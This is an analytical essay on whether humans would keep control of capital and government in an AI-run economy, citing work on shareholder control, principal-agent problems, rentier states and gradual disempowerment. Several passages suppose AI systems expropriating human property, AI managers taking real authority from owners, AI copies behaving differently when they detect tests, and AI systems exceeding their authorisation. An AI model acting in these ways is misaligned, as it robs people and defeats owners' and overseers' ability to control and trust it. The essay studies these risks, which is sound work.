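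His example is Alaska, which has roughly $1 trillion in private and state wealth. The other 49 states could strip Alaskans of their rights by amending the constitution, or defeat them in a war. He thinks they refrain mainly because total expropriation would destroy trust in everybody's property. He also points to Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned peasants' crops. The economy collapsed, and within a few years Lenin gave up on abolishing property.

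This protects humans only if AI systems see an attack on human property as an attack on property in general. Assadi names three circumstances in which they might not. A single AI system with no rivals would not have to worry about how others would react. AI systems that were far better than humans at acting together might reserve property rights for those with the same ability. Or AI systems might decide that only AI systems can own things.

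Against the first of these, he argues that AI is likely to develop gradually. He puts the chance of a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves very fast without new chips, at 5 to 10 per cent. On acting together, he argues that even perfectly rational parties can't always reveal what they know or bind themselves to keep a promise. He also notes that Amazon is vastly better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach but doesn't rob him. However, the seller in this example has the protection of police who are independent of Amazon.

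The possibility that AI systems would recognise only each other's property is harder to dismiss, because people have done something similar. The United States took the Cherokees' land in the 1830s despite its treaties with them, and the white settlers who received land did not conclude that their own titles were worthless. Assadi replies that the removal harmed the United States by making other tribes less willing to trust American offers and prolonging the Indian Wars. But that harm was much smaller than economic collapse would be, and it didn't stop the United States from taking more land.

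Assadi accepts that Tasmania is a clearer case of expropriation that benefited the expropriators. In the nineteenth century, British colonists fought a brief war against the indigenous population and moved the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. He concludes that humans are in most danger if they suddenly encounter a separate and very powerful society of AI systems. If many kinds of AI systems instead develop within mixed organisations, sharing banks, courts and contracts with humans, it is harder to rob the humans without also hurting some AI systems. He also thinks denying AI systems property would sharply divide them from humans, as slavery divided slaves from free people, and that slave revolts led to massacres on both sides.

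### Which danger to accept

Letting AI systems own property would make dilution more likely. A reader of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a LessWrong post about Salib and Goldstein's article, asked whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. Someone replying for Salib and Goldstein mentioned that humans might keep advantages in producing some goods and that sectors machines can't speed up tend to grow as a share of the economy. Both could keep human incomes up, but they would keep up humans' share of the wealth only if people saved a good part of those incomes.

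Some rules could slow the decline in humans' share of capital. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to reproduce, since copying is so easy. Fewer AI systems would also mean fewer savers competing with humans for capital. Assadi expects that companies would try to train AI systems that want to repay the cost of creating them, which would return some of the AI systems' income to human shareholders. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* argues that property and contract rights for AI systems would improve economic outcomes, so the total might grow faster even as the human share fell.

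Millidge recommends nearly the opposite. To keep their economic power, he writes, humans must prevent autonomous AI populations from emerging that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. He wants AI systems to remain tools that follow human instructions and have no long-term goals of their own. Where such tools are possible, this deals with both problems, because a tool would neither save money nor resent losing it. It would not work for ems, who have goals from the start. Millidge also recognises that if humans confiscated the earnings of independent AI systems, those systems would have a clear reason to unite against humanity. A ban on AI property would therefore be most dangerous if the ban on autonomous AI failed.

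The choice is fairly easy for someone who mainly wants a comfortable retirement. After 24 doublings with half of the new wealth leaking away, humans would own only 0.1 per cent of the economy, but they would be about 17,000 times richer than at the start. For that person, this is better than owning all of an economy whose workers have good reason to take it. The choice is much harder for someone who wants humans to decide what the economy does, because humans with 0.1 per cent of the shares would be outvoted at shareholders' meetings.

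## Does owning the capital mean controlling it?

Suppose humans avoid both dilution and expropriation and still own 90 per cent of the capital. Caplan takes it for granted that they would then be "ultimately in charge".

A reader of Caplan's review on Econlib suggested that humans would control the ems from the beginning. Hanson replied that "controlling isn't always so easy" and asked how much "control" stockholders have, but he offered no evidence. Economists and lawyers have been collecting such evidence since about 1930.

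### What shareholders can decide

Controlling a company includes at least setting its aims, approving or blocking particular decisions, replacing its managers, and understanding what it is doing. A shopkeeper who owns and works in her shop does all of this herself. Shareholders in a large company have some legal rights over each of these, but much less influence in practice if each owns very little.

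| Part of control | What shareholders can do in law | What usually happens with many small shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | Vote on changes to the company's charter | Executives choose the strategy and directors mostly accept it |
| Approving or blocking decisions | Vote on mergers and other fundamental changes | They vote on a few proposals a year, mostly written by management |
| Replacing managers | Elect the directors, who appoint the executives | Management nominates the directors, usually without a rival candidate |
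| Understanding | Receive accounts and reports | Few shareholders read them |

The law leaves nearly everything else to the directors, so shareholders' most valuable right is electing them. Shareholders who can really replace the board can indirectly control most other decisions, because directors who expect to lose their seats for ignoring shareholders will probably listen to them.

### Owners without power

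*The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (Means, 1931) defines ownership as having interests in a business and control as having powers over it. A child who inherits a factory owns it, but the child's guardian controls it. Means treated whoever actually has the power to choose a company's directors as controlling the company.

In 1929 Henry Ford and his family owned all of the Ford Motor Company and controlled it. The Pennsylvania Railroad was at the other extreme. Its largest shareholder, an association of its own employees, had 0.34 per cent of the stock, the twenty largest together had 2.7 per cent, and no director had even 0.1 per cent. Shareholders who didn't attend the annual meeting could sign a proxy giving their votes to a committee the management had picked. The management could therefore choose its own successors while owning almost none of the stock. The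 closest parallel the economist Gardiner Means could find was the Catholic Church, where the Pope selects the cardinals who elect the next Pope.

Shareholders could still revolt. In 1929 John D. Rockefeller Jr., who had 14.5 per cent of the votes in Standard Oil of Indiana, asked its chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign. Stewart refused. The whole board supported him, and he appealed to the 16,000 employees who held stock. Rockefeller had to write to the other shareholders at his own expense, and he won with 59 per cent of all the votes. Means doubted that someone with less money and prestige could have won with such a small stake. He also noted that whoever controls a company can charge the cost of such a fight to the company, so shareholders may pay for the campaign against them.

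*The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (Berle and Means, 1932) made this separation of ownership and control famous. It said that a property owner who invests in a modern corporation may become merely a "recipient of the wages of capital". Berle and Means classed 88 of America's 200 largest non-financial companies as controlled by management, but according to Cheffins, in *The Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle–Means Corporation*, they had direct evidence for only 21 of those. A government study with better data found 61 companies with no controlling owner in 1939. This separation became normal among large American companies only after the Second World War.

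Dispersed ownership is not normal everywhere. IESE, a business school, cites OECD figures showing that in 44 per cent of the world's listed companies, the three largest shareholders together own more than half of the shares. Hanson's question is much less damaging to Caplan's case in such companies, because three shareholders can agree among themselves to dismiss the chief executive.

The human owners, however, would probably be millions or billions of people with very unequal holdings, who disagree about what they want and have mostly never met. In this they are more like the shareholders of the Pennsylvania Railroad. Caplan says "they" would be in charge, as if they were one person with a 90 per cent stake.

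### Votes and money

Owning most of the shares may not bring most of the votes. If someone owns 51 per cent of company A, which owns 51 per cent of company B, she controls B with about 26 per cent of the money invested in it. Adding more companies to the chain reduces her stake further. According to Means, the Van Sweringen brothers used this method to control eight large railroads, with assets of over $2 billion, by investing less than $20 million. They held a quarter of one per cent of the capital in one of these, the Hocking Valley Railway.

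Companies can also sell shares that carry no votes. In 1925 the preferred shares of the car maker Dodge Brothers and four-fifths of its common shares carried no votes for directors, so a bank controlled the $130 million company with an investment of less than $2.25 million. Londero (2025), in *Shareholder rights*, reports that 60 per cent of countries now allow companies to depart from the rule of one share, one vote.

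These devices could work for or against humans. If humans held 90 per cent of the capital in non-voting shares, they couldn't outvote the owners of the other 10 per cent. But humans with only 0.1 per cent of the capital could still win some votes if they held the shares that elect the directors. Dilution therefore need not end humans' legal control, although the other owners would have a strong incentive to get the rules changed.

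### The owner who always says yes

A sole owner with every vote can still lose control to a manager who has his own aims and knows more than she does. Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The owner is the principal, and the manager she relies on is the agent.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. The owner has formal authority and can always reverse what the manager does. But if she knows much less than he does and their aims don't conflict too badly, she does better by approving whatever he suggests, which gives him real authority.

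Suppose a company can afford one of twenty projects, which all look the same to its owner. The best one for her would earn $10 million, but some would lose so much that picking one at random would be worse than doing nothing. Her manager has studied all twenty and recommends the one he would most enjoy running. Sometimes this is also the best one for her, and on average it earns her $6 million. She would get nothing by rejecting it, so she approves it, and the next year she is in the same position and approves again.

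She could study the projects herself. Let E be the chance that she comes to understand them, B the profit from her best project, and α the fraction of that profit she can expect from the manager's favourite. If the manager always knows the projects, her expected profit, before the cost of studying, is

E·B + (1 − E)·α·B.

With B at $10 million and α at 0.6, a 10 per cent chance of understanding the projects raises the owner's expected profit from $6 million to $6.4 million, so it is worth up to $400,000 to her. But a shareholder with 0.01 per cent of the company would gain only $40, and probably wouldn't spend a weekend researching the projects. The shareholders together might be willing to pay for the research, but each would prefer that someone else do it.

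Nobody in this example breaks the law or deceives anyone. The owner can overrule the manager at any time but never has a good enough reason to. She makes $4 million a year less on average than she would if she knew what he knows, and the company's records show only that she approved every proposal.

The example depends on the manager's favourite proposal being reasonably good for the owner. If she expected his proposals to lose money, she would do better to reject them all. Rejection is safe in Aghion and Tirole's model because doing nothing has a known value of zero. That assumption is reasonable for a new factory but not for an electricity grid. If the only alternative to the manager's plan is a blackout, the owner may have to approve the plan even if it harms her.

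She can also use her veto to get information, by refusing to approve anything until the manager proves that his project isn't one of the disastrous ones. Aghion and Tirole note that this works if she can check the proof. The proof would rule out a disaster, but it wouldn't tell her which project was best.

### Faster managers

According to Aghion and Tirole, managers have more real authority when decisions are urgent, when owners are overworked, and when there are many owners. If an opportunity will disappear soon, an owner who would otherwise have spent months learning about it looks at it briefly or not at all.

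Hanson's em economy would make nearly every decision urgent. If an owner thinks about a proposal for a week, an em manager running at typical em speed experiences a wait of about 19 years. An economy that doubles every month also grows by about 18 per cent in that week, so a company that doesn't grow while she decides falls badly behind its rivals. At today's growth rates, it would fall behind by less than 0.1 per cent.

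Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans may be unable to oversee AI workers closely because the work will be far too fast, large and complex to follow. They expect competition to make this worse, because firms that insist on strict human oversight would lose business to firms that let AI systems decide. Each owner might then willingly hand over authority to protect her profits, even if she would prefer that every owner kept it.

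This is a prediction about systems that mostly don't exist yet, and its arguments from speed and size seem weaker than the others. No shareholder can follow what 100,000 human employees do in a day either. Auditors handle this by checking a sample, and they could do the same with a billion transactions. Complexity is a harder problem, because sampling doesn't help an auditor who can't tell whether a transaction was honest. The competition argument also assumes that oversight costs more than it saves. A company without oversight may grow faster for a while and then lose everything to a mistake that oversight would have caught.

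Millidge thinks that AI managers would gain real power before they gained ownership. In his view, investors already have little control over the companies they own, because managers know the business from the inside and care about it more than people who hold shares in hundreds of firms. Investors are mostly just protected against the worst abuses. He expects AI managers to be smarter and faster than their owners, to coordinate better with one another, and to work in new industries that investors understand poorly. Humans' loss of control might therefore become irreversible while they still owned nearly everything.

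If he is right, the human share of wealth is a poor warning sign of losing control. In the earlier calculation, where 1 per cent of new wealth leaks away, humans still own 94 per cent of the capital after 12 doublings, but their managers could have made every important decision since the first month.

Still, protection against the worst abuses is valuable. People who can't tell which of two investment plans is better can usually tell when their dividends have stopped or their water is poisoned. If they can then dismiss whoever is responsible, they remain in charge in a limited but important sense.

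### Dismissing a digital manager

Rockefeller could remove Stewart because someone else could run the company and everyone accepted the result of the vote. Neither condition is certain to hold when the managers are digital.

If most of the world's managers are copies of one em or run on one AI model, an owner who dismisses one may have to hire another that behaves the same way, however many candidates there are. Owners would have more control if several developers offered managers that differed in character and had no loyalty to one another.

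An owner who dismisses a manager also needs others to enforce the dismissal. Stewart couldn't keep running Standard Oil once the banks, staff and courts had stopped recognizing his authority. A digital manager might hold the passwords to the company's machines, and digital workers might also make up the staff and run the banks and courts. Whether they would side with the owner depends partly on who controls the state.

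Owners could try to build the power of dismissal into the machines. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, imagine giving every citizen some valuable equipment and a device that can direct it, shut it down or destroy it. They admit that this might sound cartoonish and would be very risky if done badly. They also present the argument that people will need some technical means of controlling production and won't get it by default or for free, though they think this view may be too fatalistic. Such a device would let owners stop their capital from working, much as a strike stops labour, but they might not know when to use it because it wouldn't help them understand what the capital was doing.

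In other ways, digital managers would be easier to replace than human ones. The owner wouldn't owe them severance, and she could go back to last month's version if this month's behaved oddly. She could also test a copy before hiring it, for example by offering it a bribe in a simulated company. She could run a thousand such tests, far more than a human candidate would sit through. The results would be informative only if the copy couldn't tell it was being tested, or behaved the same way when it could.

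### If the managers are faithful

If ems are as docile as Caplan expects, or if developers manage to train AI systems to serve their owners faithfully, shareholders could have more control than they have ever had.

In the example with twenty projects, a perfectly faithful manager would always recommend the project that earned the owner $10 million. The owner would still approve everything without understanding it, but she would get what she wanted. Owners already try to bring managers' aims closer to their own through careful hiring, training and bonuses. Bonuses would have little effect on an AI system that can't own property, but its developer can influence its aims during training far more directly than a company can influence a human manager's.

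If owners had aims other than profit, faithful managers would carry those out too. An owner might tell her managers to accept lower returns in exchange for cleaner rivers. Today such an instruction passes through several layers of people with their own careers and opinions, and it may change considerably before it reaches a factory.

Owners could also use AI advisers to monitor managers. Small shareholders have little influence now in large part because they lack time and knowledge. A saver with shares in 500 companies who spent an hour studying each company's proposals before its annual meeting would need 500 hours a year. A digital adviser at $2 an hour would do this for $1,000, or a tenth of a cent each if a million savers shared the analysis. The adviser could then vote each saver's shares as she wished, so a million people who had never met could act together almost as easily as a single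 large shareholder like Rockefeller.

This would be a big change from how large investors behave today. Institutional investors own nearly half of all listed shares, according to the OECD (2025). Cheffins writes that the leading ones now own enough of large American companies to put real pressure on executives if they worked together. They mostly stay passive, and the growth of index funds encourages this, because index funds attract investors by being simple and cheap and have little reason to spend money studying companies. Cheap advisers would remove much of this reason for staying passive. Trammell and Ho suggest that a state investment fund could likewise give citizens a cheap way to use their shareholder rights in their collective interest.

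Both solutions add another agent, however. A saver who can't judge her company's manager may not be able to judge her adviser or the people running the fund either. If the adviser and the manager run on the same model, the adviser may miss the manager's mistakes or even side with the manager. But advice is easier to check than management, because the saver can ask three advisers from rival developers the same question and look into any disagreements.

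The adviser also needs information from the manager. Aghion and Tirole show that managers whose aims differ a lot from the owner's have reason to tell her less, because a well-informed owner is more likely to overrule them. Advisers would therefore get the most help from managers whose aims are close to the owner's, even though those managers need the least oversight.

A manager's faithfulness could also weaken the owner's oversight. If the manager's favourite project earns the owner 99 per cent of the best possible profit, a 10 per cent chance of understanding the projects is worth only $10,000 to her instead of $400,000, so it makes sense for her to stop checking. If the manager's aims later drift and his favourites earn her only $3 million on average, she may blame a run of bad years because she doesn't know that another project would have earned $10 million. To catch such drift, owners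 who relied on faithful managers would have to keep paying for checks that seemed wasteful.

So the optimistic case requires managers whose aims match the owners' and keep matching them, and an independent way to find out if they don't. Evidence from 2026 shows that AI systems do not yet reliably stay within what they are authorised to do. Developers may fix this, but until they do, an owner who hands her company to an AI manager has no guarantee that it will act in her interests.

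### How an observer could tell

Owning most of the capital puts people in charge, as Caplan concludes, only if they have the votes and can use them together. They, or advisers they have good reason to trust, must also be able to tell good management from bad. A replacement manager must be available, and the old one must actually lose power when dismissed. Owners who understand little can still be in charge if their managers are faithful, but only for as long as the managers remain so. Without these conditions, ownership gives them little more than an income.

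An owner who approves everything a manager proposes might have a perfect manager or no control at all, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by looking at whom a company's decisions benefit, how often owners overrule managers, or whom people try to win over when they want something. If salesmen and lobbyists all court the AI manager and ignore the shareholders, the shareholders probably don't decide much. Counting overruled proposals is less reliable, since a manager who expects a refusal may never make the proposal.

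The clearest evidence of whether owners control their capital would come from a real conflict with their managers. If owners ordered something costly that the managers opposed, such as closing a profitable data centre, the test would be whether it closed and stayed closed. Another test would be whether the company behaved differently after owners dismissed a manager. Such conflicts might be rare in a prosperous economy, so owners who wanted to know whether they had control would have to provoke a few before they needed to win one.

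High dividends would be weak evidence that people control the capital they own. In the 1920s, some American companies put their shares into voting trusts, in which trustees cast all the votes and investors held certificates instead of shares. Means writes that these certificates entitled investors to a share of whatever the directors chose to distribute. One such trust could run for up to thirty years without the investors' renewed consent. The investors may have earned a lot, but if the directors had decided to pay them less, the investors couldn't have voted them out.

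## Would governments still serve people whose work they do not need?

Shareholders who dismiss a manager need a court to recognise the vote and police to remove him if he won't leave. The state controls the courts and police and decides what counts as property, so a government can take almost everything from owners while leaving the shares in their names. If a woman owns a data centre that earns $10 million a year, a 95 per cent tax would leave her $500,000. A law against switching off AI systems would leave her the income but take away much of her control, and nationalisation without compensation would take both.

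A government can also support people who own very little. Suppose dilution had left humans with only 0.1 per cent of the capital. In an economy with an income of 1,000, nearly all of it from capital, they would earn about 1. But a government under their control could tax all income at 20 per cent and pay them 200. However, Trammell and Ho point out that a state can tax and regulate only firms that do business in its jurisdiction, whereas shareholders receive their dividends wherever a company moves.

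So humans could keep all their property and then lose it to a government they didn't control, or lose most of it and regain an income through politics. Which outcome is more likely depends partly on why governments serve people now.

### What governments need from people

Elections give governments an obvious reason to serve their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a less visible reason may matter more: governments can't function without the people they govern. Most governments rely largely on taxes from their citizens, so they gain when people are skilled and productive. Soldiers and police have relatives among the population and can refuse an order to fire on it. Officials use some of their own judgement when they apply the law. Even a totalitarian regime needs people to staff its secret police.

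Governments' need for people's work may have helped create the institutions people now rely on. A government that wanted skilled workers had a reason to build schools, and one that wanted motivated soldiers had a reason to extend political rights.

AI could end governments' reliance on their citizens' work one step at a time. Each step would look sensible when a government took it, so citizens could lose power without anyone wanting them to. Taxes on AI companies could replace taxes on wages. Automated weapons and surveillance could replace soldiers and police, and a government that didn't automate would worry about rivals that did. AI officials would be cheaper than human ones, and if they worked as intended, they wouldn't take bribes or build a following.

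Citizens would still have their votes. Today, if a government loses an election and refuses to leave, people may stop paying taxes or go on strike, officials may ignore its instructions, and the army may decline to protect it. But if software did all the work, paid all the taxes and guarded all the buildings, the same government would risk very little by staying. Kulveit and colleagues also expect that such a government could predict protests and break them up before they grew, so citizens could no longer turn to revolution as a last resort.

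This last step assumes that the machines obey whoever holds office, but a developer could build a police robot that refuses illegal orders, perhaps more reliably than a frightened recruit would. How much this protects citizens depends on who decides which orders are illegal and who can retrain the robot. Citizens might be safer than they are with human police if an independent court does both. If the government does, it could make the robots follow any order, and citizens could not appeal to their conscience as they can with human officers.

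Accepting the argument also means assuming that governments serve people mainly because they need them, and that habit and conviction would not be enough without that need. Kulveit and colleagues can't show this directly, since no government has ever been able to do without its people. They say the effect of this dependence is hard to notice for the same reason.

### Could other parts of society correct the government?

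Kulveit and colleagues consider the natural objection that a failure in the economy, culture or the state might not spread to the others, because the three seem to keep one another in check. Governments regulate companies, for example, and public opinion restrains governments.

One reply is that the same connections between money, law and public attitudes can do harm just as easily. For decades, the tobacco industry used its money to influence both the law and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers with AI could spend some of that profit on lobbying and advertising against any limits, and the absence of limits would then increase their profits.

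Solving one of these problems can also create another. Suppose AI systems take over everybody's jobs and the government pays each person $30,000 a year to replace their lost wages. Nobody is poorer, but the government no longer depends on people's taxes, and people now depend on payments that it could threaten to stop. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from the economy to the state. Similarly, a government that protects people from manipulative AI media gains some power over what they read. Giving voters more direct power over the government would guard against that, but it would also leave the government more exposed to whatever the media had persuaded voters to want.

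These examples show that harm can spread from one part of society to another, but not that it usually spreads faster than it is corrected. Many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted advertising, against the wishes of a rich industry. But Kulveit and colleagues have a reason to expect less correction with AI. Health ministries never needed more smoking to do their jobs, whereas AI would be useful to the ministry, the company it regulates and the newspaper that reports on both, so all three would have reasons to give it more work.

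People could measure the strength of this feedback as it happened. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how complex new laws become, how much courts and police rely on AI, and whether decisions made through economic power increasingly become political decisions.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *The Intelligence Curse* by asking what powerful organisations gain from ordinary people. Kulveit and colleagues worry that influence will pass to AI systems, whereas Drago and Laine expect humans to keep running the most powerful organisations, at least for a while, but to lose their reasons to look after everyone else.

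One argument is that states and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten their hold on power. Technology companies, for instance, have given programmers free meals and done their laundry because good programmers were hard to replace.

Drago and Laine argue that demand for human teachers won't help if nobody has a reason to fund schools. They are answering the common claim that people will always want humans for some jobs, such as teaching. Suppose a child's education costs the state $150,000 and raises the tax she later pays by $300,000. Even a government that doesn't care about children would gain by funding it. If she will never earn a wage, the government spends the same $150,000 and gets no extra tax back, even if her parents want a human to teach her.

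Competition between countries might make this worse. Drago and Laine say that a state that taxed AI companies to pay for a universal basic income could fall behind states that didn't. If two economies started at the same size, and one grew 15 per cent a year by reinvesting nearly everything while the other grew 10 per cent because it supported its citizens, the first would be almost twice as large after 15 years. That matters if the larger country can dictate to the smaller one. But plenty of small, generous countries exist today beside much larger neighbours, so falling behind doesn't always force a country to change.

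Drago and Laine accept that cultures and institutions can resist an incentive for a long time, but they think incentives determine what societies do in the long run. They give an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could fight with bronze weapons dominated everyone else. Iron was cheap enough to arm whole infantries, after which power spread out and economic inequality fell. Automated armies could reverse this if a few people could field them without recruiting anyone.

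### Why rulers gave people the vote

The ancient example is far removed from modern elections, but *Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel 2021) makes the case with more recent history. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the past two centuries. Democracy in some Greek cities also lasted a couple of centuries and then largely disappeared, so the modern trend toward democracy is not very reassuring by itself.

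Garfinkel explains the modern rise of democracy with a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which industrialization made democracy less threatening to elites and more dangerous to resist. Before industry, elites lived off land. Poor voters could demand that the government divide up the large estates, which could still grow wheat afterward. Dividing up a car factory is much harder, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also benefited from some of what voters asked for, such as schools. Refusing reform became more dangerous because workers lived close together in cities, could halt production, and served in mass armies.

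Automation would undo both changes. Elites could ignore strikes and perhaps use machines to suppress protests. They would also have more to fear from voters, because most people might live on welfare payments and see no connection between wealth and merit. Redistribution would disrupt production less if machines did the work. The previous argument was that elites would no longer suffer much for ignoring voters. Garfinkel adds that obeying voters would become expensive for the people who owned the machines.

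This second part depends on who owns the capital. In Hanson's scenario, humans own everything at the start, and if they owned it fairly equally, most voters would share the owners' interests. The second part applies much better to a country where a few families own the machines and everybody else owns nothing.

Garfinkel thinks the theory captures only part of the truth. He gave about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller portion of people will live in democracies a thousand years from now than today, assuming that people and states still exist. A reader suggested staying closer to 50/50 until someone had counted how often trends lasting a couple of centuries reverse. Some cultural changes, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted far longer.

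von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, reviews the evidence for several explanations of why elites shared power. Fear of revolt does less well than one might expect. Countries with heavily armed citizens are not noticeably more likely to be democratic, and the Libyans who overthrew Gaddafi had plenty of guns but still needed NATO's air force. However, guns per person is a poor measure of how afraid a government is. Earl Grey, who introduced Britain's electoral reform of 1832, is supposed to have said that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". A revolt can frighten a government that expects to win, because winning may be costly.

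The military explanation has better support. Most European countries passed their universal suffrage laws around major wars, when governments needed soldiers and money and had to offer something in return. The need for educated workers probably mattered too, but von Knebel notes that schooling took decades to yield benefits, and any single factory owner gained little from it.

If people won the vote because governments needed mass armies, the end of mass armies should have put the vote at risk. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973 and did not take the vote away from anyone. This is some evidence that rights can outlast the need that led governments to grant them. But the government still needed workers, taxpayers and volunteer soldiers, so only one of its reasons for letting people vote had weakened.

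Democracy may also survive because it makes countries richer. Von Knebel cites a finding that democratising makes countries about 20 per cent richer per person. But if part of that advantage comes from free and educated people having better ideas, a dictatorship might catch up by getting ideas from AI systems.

### Does oil make governments less democratic?

No country has automated all its work, but several have governments that get most of their income from something other than their citizens' labour. Political scientists call these countries rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues use them as a preview of what AI might do, as do Drago and Laine.

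In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) tested the idea on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Earlier scholars had mostly studied the Middle East, where nearly all governments had been authoritarian since independence, so they couldn't separate the effect of oil from those of religion, culture or colonial history. Ross measured reliance on oil as the value of fuel exports divided by GDP. In 1995 the figure was about 46 per cent in Kuwait, 34 per cent in Saudi Arabia, 19 per cent in Venezuela and 13 per cent in Norway. His regressions controlled for other influences, including income and Islam, and he concluded that oil and mineral wealth tend to make states less democratic.

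Ross considered three ways oil wealth could hinder democracy. A government with oil money can tax people lightly and spend generously, which gives them less reason to demand a say. It can pay for more police and soldiers. Or the country may get rich without the social changes, such as better education, that usually come with growth and lead to democracy. But Ross also quotes John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist who found little evidence that taxation there had ever led to demands for democracy, although heavy taxes had caused revolts.

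Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the whole finding in 2011. They followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and did not find that countries became more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals.

The two designs can give different answers even when all the data are correct. Suppose a kingdom strikes oil and remains a kingdom, while a republic never finds any. Comparing the two countries links oil with autocracy, but comparing the kingdom with its own past shows no effect, because it was already an autocracy. Researchers who compare countries can use regressions to adjust for such differences, but only for those they have measured. Comparing the kingdom with its past can also mislead, because without oil it might have become a republic. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened, for example from similar countries nearby that had no oil.

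Andersen and Ross (2012) re-examined Haber and Menaldo's analysis in *The Big Oil Change*. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, suggest that oil may harm democracy only at certain times, such as after the price rise of the 1970s, or only in certain places. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic, and oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. If the effect began in the 1970s, it would show up clearly in Ross's data, which start in 1971, but could get lost in records that cover two centuries.

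Some of the most useful evidence comes from differences between oil states. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and in both, one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand live births to 9. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain such differences largely by threats to the ruler, who bought people off with public services where a revolt seemed possible.

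Norway is a different kind of exception, because it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials and an effective legal system, when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a study showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but not those that were already fairly democratic. On this evidence, existing democracies would have a good chance of surviving a large new source of income that needed few workers.

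### How much is AI like oil?

By one common definition, a rentier state gets its income from foreigners, receives it directly, and needs only a few people to produce it. An AI economy fits the last part best, since much of its income would come from customers at home and go to companies first. But Ross notes that the definition seems to cover many mineral exporters, where the state collects its share partly through company taxes, and a state could tax AI companies in the same way. Company taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, according to Drago and Laine, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's revenue and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would treat a shift towards such figures in other rich countries as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun. But Norway has not neglected its citizens, so such a shift could happen without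 governments neglecting theirs.

Oil frees a government from only some of its needs, and full automation might free it from the rest.

| What a government needs people for | Ordinary economy | Oil state | Fully automated economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing most of the wealth | Yes | Only a few people | No |
| Paying taxes on wages | Yes | Much less | No |
| Serving as soldiers and police | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |
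| Working as officials | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |

The ruler of Oman had reason to fear a revolt partly because his soldiers were people. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would sway an autocrat with advanced AI, who could spot nearly every threat early and use drones against the rest. They add that a ruler who makes concessions out of fear can take them back when the fear passes. Comparisons with oil states may therefore understate the risks of automation.

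Comparing AI economies with oil states may exaggerate the danger in some respects. Many poor countries found oil before they had strong courts or an educated public. The richest democracies would enter an AI economy with both, as Norway did when it found oil.

Owners might also have some of the leverage that workers lost. If humans still held most of the capital, they would pay most of the taxes, and they might invest elsewhere if a government mistreated them. But a data centre full of obedient AI workers is easier to seize than a factory was in 1900, because a government that took over a factory still needed its engineers and workers to cooperate. The government would still need replacement chips for the data centre, so if its country couldn't make them, it would have to worry about offending foreign suppliers.

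Richer countries are more likely to be democratic, though oil states seem to be an exception. In a chapter for an Oxford handbook on AI governance, the political scientist Boix says that industrialisation helped to bring about mass politics by raising living standards as well as by changing where people lived and worked. AI could raise living standards much further while taking the work away. This should make democracies safer if wealth protects them whatever its source, but if wealth protects them only when people earn it by working, AI income is more like oil income. Ross's finding supports the second possibility, and Haber and Menaldo's weakens it.

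### Pensioners and disabled people

Trammell and Ho point out that essentially every developed country already makes large payments to people whose labour employers don't value much, including the poor, the disabled and especially the elderly. They see no fundamental reason why such payments couldn't continue indefinitely.

This rules out the simplest version of the pessimists' claim, that governments neglect anyone who doesn't produce. It is weaker evidence against the version Drago and Laine defend, because pensioners vote and can remove a government that cuts their pensions. People who can't vote, such as some with severe mental disabilities, would be a better test. Governments support many of them, though these people have relatives who vote and work.

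Today's payments also come from societies that still depend on human work. Workers who pay for pensions have parents and expect to grow old themselves. If nobody worked, the money would have to come from owners of capital, who might never expect to need the payments. The evidence shows that a society of workers will support a minority who don't work, but not whether a small group of owners would support nearly everybody else.

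Trammell and Ho explain how such support could last even if every owner were selfish and the recipients couldn't threaten anyone. Suppose 1,000 owners each owe $1 million a year in tax. If one refuses, the taxes of the other 999 fund the courts and police that make him pay. Each of the others keeps paying because he would be forced to pay too if he stopped.

However, 600 owners could refuse together, agreeing to keep punishing theft and fraud but to stop paying for anybody else's upkeep. Each would save $1 million a year, minus what they still spent on courts and police. Trammell and Ho admit that a shock or a renegotiation among the wealthy could upset the arrangement. They point out that the same reasoning could support a world in which robot owners made voluntary annual gifts to everyone else, and as far as they know, nobody proposes relying on that.

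So the reply works if the people who benefit from the payments can still punish a government or group of owners that stops paying, or if the owners can't easily agree on a new rule. Having many owners would help with both. A million owners would find it harder than a thousand to renegotiate in secret, and more of them would have friends or children among the recipients.

### Acting before the leverage goes

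Voters still supply most of the taxes, soldiers and officials, so they could use that power to secure their future position before it is clear who is right. Norway's experience with oil suggests that institutions built before the money arrives do much better than those built afterwards.

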